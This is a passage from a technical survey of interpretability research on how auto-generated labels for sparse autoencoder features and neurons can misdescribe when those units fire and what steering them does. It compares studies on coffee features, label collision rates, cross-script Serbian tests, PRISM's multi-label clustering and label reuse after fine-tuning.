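The coffee units in the previous section were invented, but real coffee features have similar problems. Researchers have documented several other ways a feature's label can mislead readers about its behaviour.

### Same label, different firing

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features. More than 150 of these features have a label that mentions coffee.

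All of these features fired on at least one token in a list of coffee terms, but often not on the expected ones. In layer 27, a feature labelled "words related to coffee" fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica". Two other features in that layer have labels about coffee and culture. Both fired on "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only one fired on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino", and the labels don't show which one.

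Layer 18 has five coffee features. For each of them, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should fit its label especially well, such as "Merlot" for the feature about wine and coffee and "latte art" for the one about café culture. If the labels distinguish the features, each set of terms should activate its own feature more strongly than it activates the other four. After rescaling, this happened for two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance.

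The terms had no surrounding text, which made them an unfair test of at least one feature. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" hardly responded to any of the sets, because it fires mainly after phrases like "cup of" and "drank" and not on "coffee" alone. But it also fires on "cup of poison", so the label is wrong in a way that the list of terms could not reveal.

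Three features in different layers have the same label, "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues steered each one at seven coefficients from 1 to 50, using the prompt "My favorite drink is", which the model normally continues with a margarita.

| Layer | What the feature fires on | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | coffee terms and words near them | still a margarita at 2, with a mention of coffee drinks; mostly the word "coffee" repeated at 5 |
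| 19 | coffee terms and words near them | coffee from 5; a string of words like "beans" and "grounds" at 30 |
| 29 | the fragment "coff", as in "coffin" | still a margarita at 5; coffee from 10; incoherent at 50 |

The layer 29 feature does not fire on the ordinary word "coffee", because that word is a single token. Steering the feature still makes the model write about coffee, and that result alone would seem to confirm the label. But when Ronge and colleagues steered it down on a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin", which revealed a problem with the label. Another feature, labelled as about Morocco, also fires on words like "morsel". Steering it up made the model write "Morocco" after a prompt about North African countries, but it made the model write "morning" repeatedly after "My day starts".

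The different coefficients in the table are weak evidence that the features do different things. Feature activations were generally larger in later layers, so the same coefficient may make a relatively smaller change there. A fairer comparison would choose coefficients that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, as Paulo and colleagues did for intervention scoring.

In layer 18, features with similar labels mostly had similar effects. Three of the five features changed the answer to coffee at a coefficient of 2, and a fourth did so at 5. The fifth, the feature about wine and coffee, produced cold water at 5 and wine at 10. Each result is a single continuation of one prompt, so small differences between features may be due to chance.

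Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to test how far earlier claims generalise, not to estimate how often labels fail. They also did not compare matched pairs, and a procedure that matches features by direction or firing might never pair the layer 29 feature with the one in layer 19. Their results are more relevant to how often features with different behaviour get similar labels. A researcher who used labels to look for the counterpart of a coffee feature would find five candidates in layer 18 alone.

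Measuring how much the two features' activations overlap on the same text would reveal these cases. The text should include words spelled like "coffee", such as "coffin", and familiar phrases with an unexpected ending, such as "cup of poison". Ordinary passages about coffee would not distinguish a feature for the drink from one for the phrase "cup of".

### How often labels collide

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, provide a rate for a related problem, in which features with very different directions get similar labels. They took 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and computed two cosines for every pair, one between the decoder directions and one between the label embeddings. Let $D$ be the 10% of pairs with the lowest direction similarity, $s_{ij}$ the label similarity of features $i$ and $j$, and $q_{90}$ the value that only the top 10% of label similarities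 reach. The collision rate is

$$\text{collision rate}=\frac{|\{(i,j)\in D:\ s_{ij}\ge q_{90}\}|}{|D|}.$$

There are about two million pairs, so $D$ contains about 200,000 of them. If labels were unrelated to directions, 10% of the pairs in $D$ would have label similarities in the top 10%.

| Labels | Collision rate | Average label similarity in $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 15.92% | 0.475 |
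| Neuronpedia's labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

Surprisingly, the rate for the default labels is above 10%, which means that features with the most distant directions were more likely than average to have very similar labels. Vague labels alone would not explain this, because if they were spread randomly over the features, the rate would still be near 10%. One possible explanation is that the lowest cosines are negative, and features that point in opposite directions may concern the same subject, as features for opening and closing brackets might.

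The features and directions were the same in all three rows, so the explainer alone can change the collision rate by a factor of four. A high rate is therefore not evidence that an SAE's features are hard to distinguish. SAEExplainer's labels also tend to be longer and more specific, which may lower their similarity even when they describe the features no better.

The measure has two limits as a warning about stability. It always counts the top 10% of label similarities as high, so it cannot detect an explainer that gives nearly the same label to every feature. It also compares labels with the features' directions, not with when they fire, and two features with distant directions can still fire on the same text. A collision, meaning similar labels on distant directions, is therefore a reason to measure the pair's activation overlap, not proof that either label is wrong.

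### Labels broader than the unit

A feature may fire on a concept in English but not in another language or script. Its label is then too broad, and nobody will notice if all the test passages are in English. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), Karne tests this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss, so a sentence can appear in both with the same words and meaning.

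Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each also had a paraphrase, checked by native speakers, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran all of these through Gemma 3 27B, used an SAE at each layer to find the set of features active on the last token, and measured how much these sets overlap for two versions of a sentence. The formula is the same as for activation overlap, but here it compares the sets of features active on two texts, rather than the sets of texts that activate two features.

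| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap across layers |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning (English and unrelated Russian) | 0.13 |

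The overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in one layer and averaged 0.39. The average is the fairer comparison with the random baseline of 0.13, which is also an average. If each text activates 22 features, the two texts share about 12 at an overlap of 0.39, compared with 16 at 0.57 and 5 at 0.13. Many features therefore respond to something like meaning, but more than a third of those active on a sentence change when its script, language and wording change.

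The second half of the study examined individual labels from Neuronpedia. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose labels describe content rather than spelling, formatting or a language. Such a feature should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it did not.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
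|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A layer 40 feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. In layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts was about four times the rate for English paraphrases. This ratio exaggerates the difference between languages because Karne selected features that fired on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this bias because neither was used in the selection. In layer 53, features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). In layer 16 there was no clear difference.

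Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training, and Cyrillic Serbian is rare on the web. This would fit the order of the miss rates, but the study does not test it directly. The same sentence also takes about 14% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin, but this difference was only weakly related to the overlap between the two scripts' feature sets, so it is unlikely to explain the lower overlap. That check did not cover the misses of individual features.

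A large share of the misses probably come from labels that describe only part of what activates a feature, rather than from features failing to detect a concept that was present. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but did not fire in Cyrillic. The label does not explain why the feature fired on the English and Russian versions, so this miss is hardly a failure to detect emergency preparedness. Karne did this check alone and could see the script and layer, and a sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 12 points.

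Reading only the last token may also add misses. A feature that fires on the word for an athlete in the middle of a sentence counts as a miss if it does not fire on the last token. Still, the features clearly respond to something about the sentences, since they did not fire on the last token of unrelated sentences between 77% and 96% of the time.

Karne did not compare features from different training runs, but labels could mislead such a comparison. If two runs each produce a feature labelled "Olympic athletes", and the explainer saw only English examples, the labels will match however much the features differ on Serbian text. A researcher can check for such differences by running both features on the same sentences in several languages and scripts, and computing their activation overlap separately for each language and script. A single average over mostly English text would hide the difference.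 Preparing the Serbian sentences in both scripts takes little work, because a program can convert the text.

### One label for several meanings

A label can also describe one meaning of a feature correctly and leave out the others. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that also fires on exposure in photography. When they steered the feature down, the model stopped using the word "exposure" in a passage about camera settings.

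*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that tries to avoid this by giving each unit several labels. PRISM first collects about 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of a unit's activations. A text-embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and the k-means algorithm groups the vectors into five clusters. An explainer then labels each cluster using the 20 excerpts in it that activate the unit most strongly. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had described as possibly having a single meaning, PRISM produced one label about quantities and time periods and another about indefinite articles.

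In an invented example, units A and B each fire on 100 passages. They share 60 passages about dates, but A's other 40 are about sports scores and B's other 40 are about phone numbers. If both fire most strongly on dates, an explainer given only the strongest examples will label both "dates". The labels match, but the units share only 60 of the 140 passages on which either fires, an activation overlap of 0.43.

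Clustering could give A the labels "dates" and "sports scores", and B the labels "dates" and "phone numbers". If each label counts in proportion to the passages it covers, A and B share 60% of their meaning. Labels are weighted this way because a match on 60 passages is much better evidence than a match on three.

Kopf and colleagues compute a polysemanticity score, based on the average similarity among one unit's labels. A low similarity suggests that the unit has several unrelated meanings. The score helps find units that a single label cannot cover, but two units with equal scores may have quite different meanings. For example, a unit labelled "dates" and "sports scores" would have about the same score as one labelled "dates" and "phone numbers", because the two pairs of labels are probably about equally similar.

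The evidence for PRISM's labels is better for neurons than for SAE features. To test a label, Kopf and colleagues generated ten texts from it and measured how often those texts activated the unit more strongly than random texts did. Guessing would score 0.5. The table compares PRISM with the earlier single-label method on the same units.

| Units | Earlier method | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
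|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM's score is the best of five labels, while the earlier methods had only one attempt, so its score is higher partly by chance. Kopf and colleagues write that the best PRISM label had the highest score in every case, but the earlier method scored higher in their Gemma results. For SAE features, the average PRISM label did no better than guessing. Some of PRISM's clusters therefore probably do not correspond to a separate meaning, and two features could appear to differ because their secondary labels are poor.

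Clustering can cause the same problem. It always produces five clusters, and it sorts excerpts of up to 512 tokens by their overall subject. A feature that fires only on the word "however" might get one cluster of legal texts and another of film reviews. A different set of excerpts could produce different clusters and labels for the same unit. A check for hidden meanings should therefore cluster each unit's activating text twice, on separate samples. The agreement between the two units' labels should be judged only against how well each unit's own two sets of labels agree. Clustering only the passages on which exactly one of the two units fires would be more direct, because the 60 shared passages about dates would no longer dominate.

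### Old labels on a changed model

When researchers fine-tune a model but keep the old SAE and its labels, the labels and decoder directions are the same before and after fine-tuning. Their perfect similarity is therefore not evidence that a feature has survived.

In Chopra's experiment, described in the first section, the feature activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine of only 0.557. We can't tell from this how many features survived. If the same number of features were active before and after, all equally strongly, a cosine of about 0.56 would mean that 56% of the active features were the same and the rest had been replaced. Almost half the labels would then no longer apply to this text. But if only two features were active, with strengths of 4 and 1 before fine-tuning and 1 and 3 after, the cosine would be 0.54 even though both features fired each time. Both labels may still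 be right about when the features fire, but a researcher who uses only the strongest feature to summarise the text would get a different answer after fine-tuning.

The CLIP result from the first section, in which the old SAE did worse than a vector of zeros, is harder to reconcile with keeping the labels. However good those labels had once been, the old features no longer usefully described the model's activations. The model may still have the concepts, because fine-tuning could have shifted or rotated them into directions that the old SAE's features don't match. A newly trained SAE might find them again.

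Good reconstruction would not prove that the labels still apply, either. The small SAE in the first section had three directions, 120 degrees apart. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the whole layer by 120 degrees. The second concept used to produce the activation $(-1,\,1.73)$ and now produces $(-1,\,-1.73)$. The old SAE reconstructs this perfectly, but with its third feature instead of its second. The other two concepts move likewise, so all three labels are wrong even though the reconstruction error is still zero. Real fine-tuning is very unlikely to do exactly this, but it may do something similar to a few neighbouring features.

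A better test begins by measuring the SAE's reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model. If the error has risen sharply, the researcher should not reuse the labels. Otherwise, the researcher can run both models on the same text and measure how much each feature's activations overlap between them. This text should come from both the fine-tuning task and elsewhere, since a feature might change on one and not the other. Features with low overlap need new labels, written from text that activates them in the fine-tuned model. Steering a feature in both models would then test whether its effects have changed, which comparing activations cannot show.

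### Different labels, same behaviour

A judge can also count a feature as changed when only its label differs. The clearest cases are single units with two labels, because the unit's behaviour is certain to be the same. Karne used two explainers and printed both labels for 23 features. Six pairs are identical apart from capital letters. Most of the others differ in how general they are, such as "airport" and "airport security", or "mice" and "animals in studies". Karne chose examples in which the explainers broadly agreed, so other features may have labels that differ more. If the two labels in each pair had come from different training runs, a strict judge would have counted several of these features as changed.

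Training an explainer further can have the same effect. He et al. trained a language model to write a label from a feature's decoder direction. The model first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. Over two more rounds, it learned to prefer labels that helped another model write text that strongly activated the feature. For one feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the first label was about naval ships and their specifications. After the two rounds, the label was about the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and about cancelled ships and what became of the others.

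He and colleagues tested these labels for the same feature by generating ten sentences from each and counting how many reached half of the feature's highest recorded activation. None of the sentences from the first label did, compared with all ten from the last. The first label may be true of most text that activates the feature and still be too general to produce such text. The test also favours specific labels, as Oikarinen and colleagues warned about generated text, and SAEExplainer is trained to do well on a similar measure. When He and colleagues gave SAEExplainer more candidate labels to choose from, the share of activating sentences rose, but the labels became worse at identifying the feature's effects on output.

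When one label is more general than the other, one of them may be better. Testing both on the same natural passages would help show whether it is, since a label that is too general will predict firing on many passages where the feature doesn't fire. If both predict about equally well, the labels differ only in wording.

The other common reason for different labels is that one describes a feature's inputs and the other its effect on the output. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiment, only 41 of 100 features had similar labels of the two kinds, even though every label had passed both tests. This is the best measurement of how often two valid labels of one unit can disagree. An input label may be an especially poor guide to what a feature does late in the model. At 90% of Gemma 2 9B's depth, SAEExplainer's labels still scored above 80% at predicting inputs, but their score for predicting effects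 on output fell to its lowest value. To check whether this explains a difference, one can label both units from inputs and both from outputs, and compare only labels of the same kind.

Measured cases with two separate units are hard to find, because they require evidence that the units fire on the same text and have the same effects, as well as two different labels. Similar directions are not enough, as a pair of features from He and colleagues shows. Neuronpedia's default labels describe the first feature as phrases about possession and the second as the word "have", which seem to differ only in wording. SAEExplainer's labels are much more alike, but they describe the first feature as firing on "has" and the second as firing mainly on "have" and "had". If SAEExplainer's labels are right, the two features rarely fire on the same word, so they do differ, but not in the way the default labels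 describe.

A researcher could settle such a case by running cross-prediction on the tokens where only one of the features fires. If SAEExplainer's labels are right, the first feature will fire alone mostly on "has", and the second mostly on "have" or "had".
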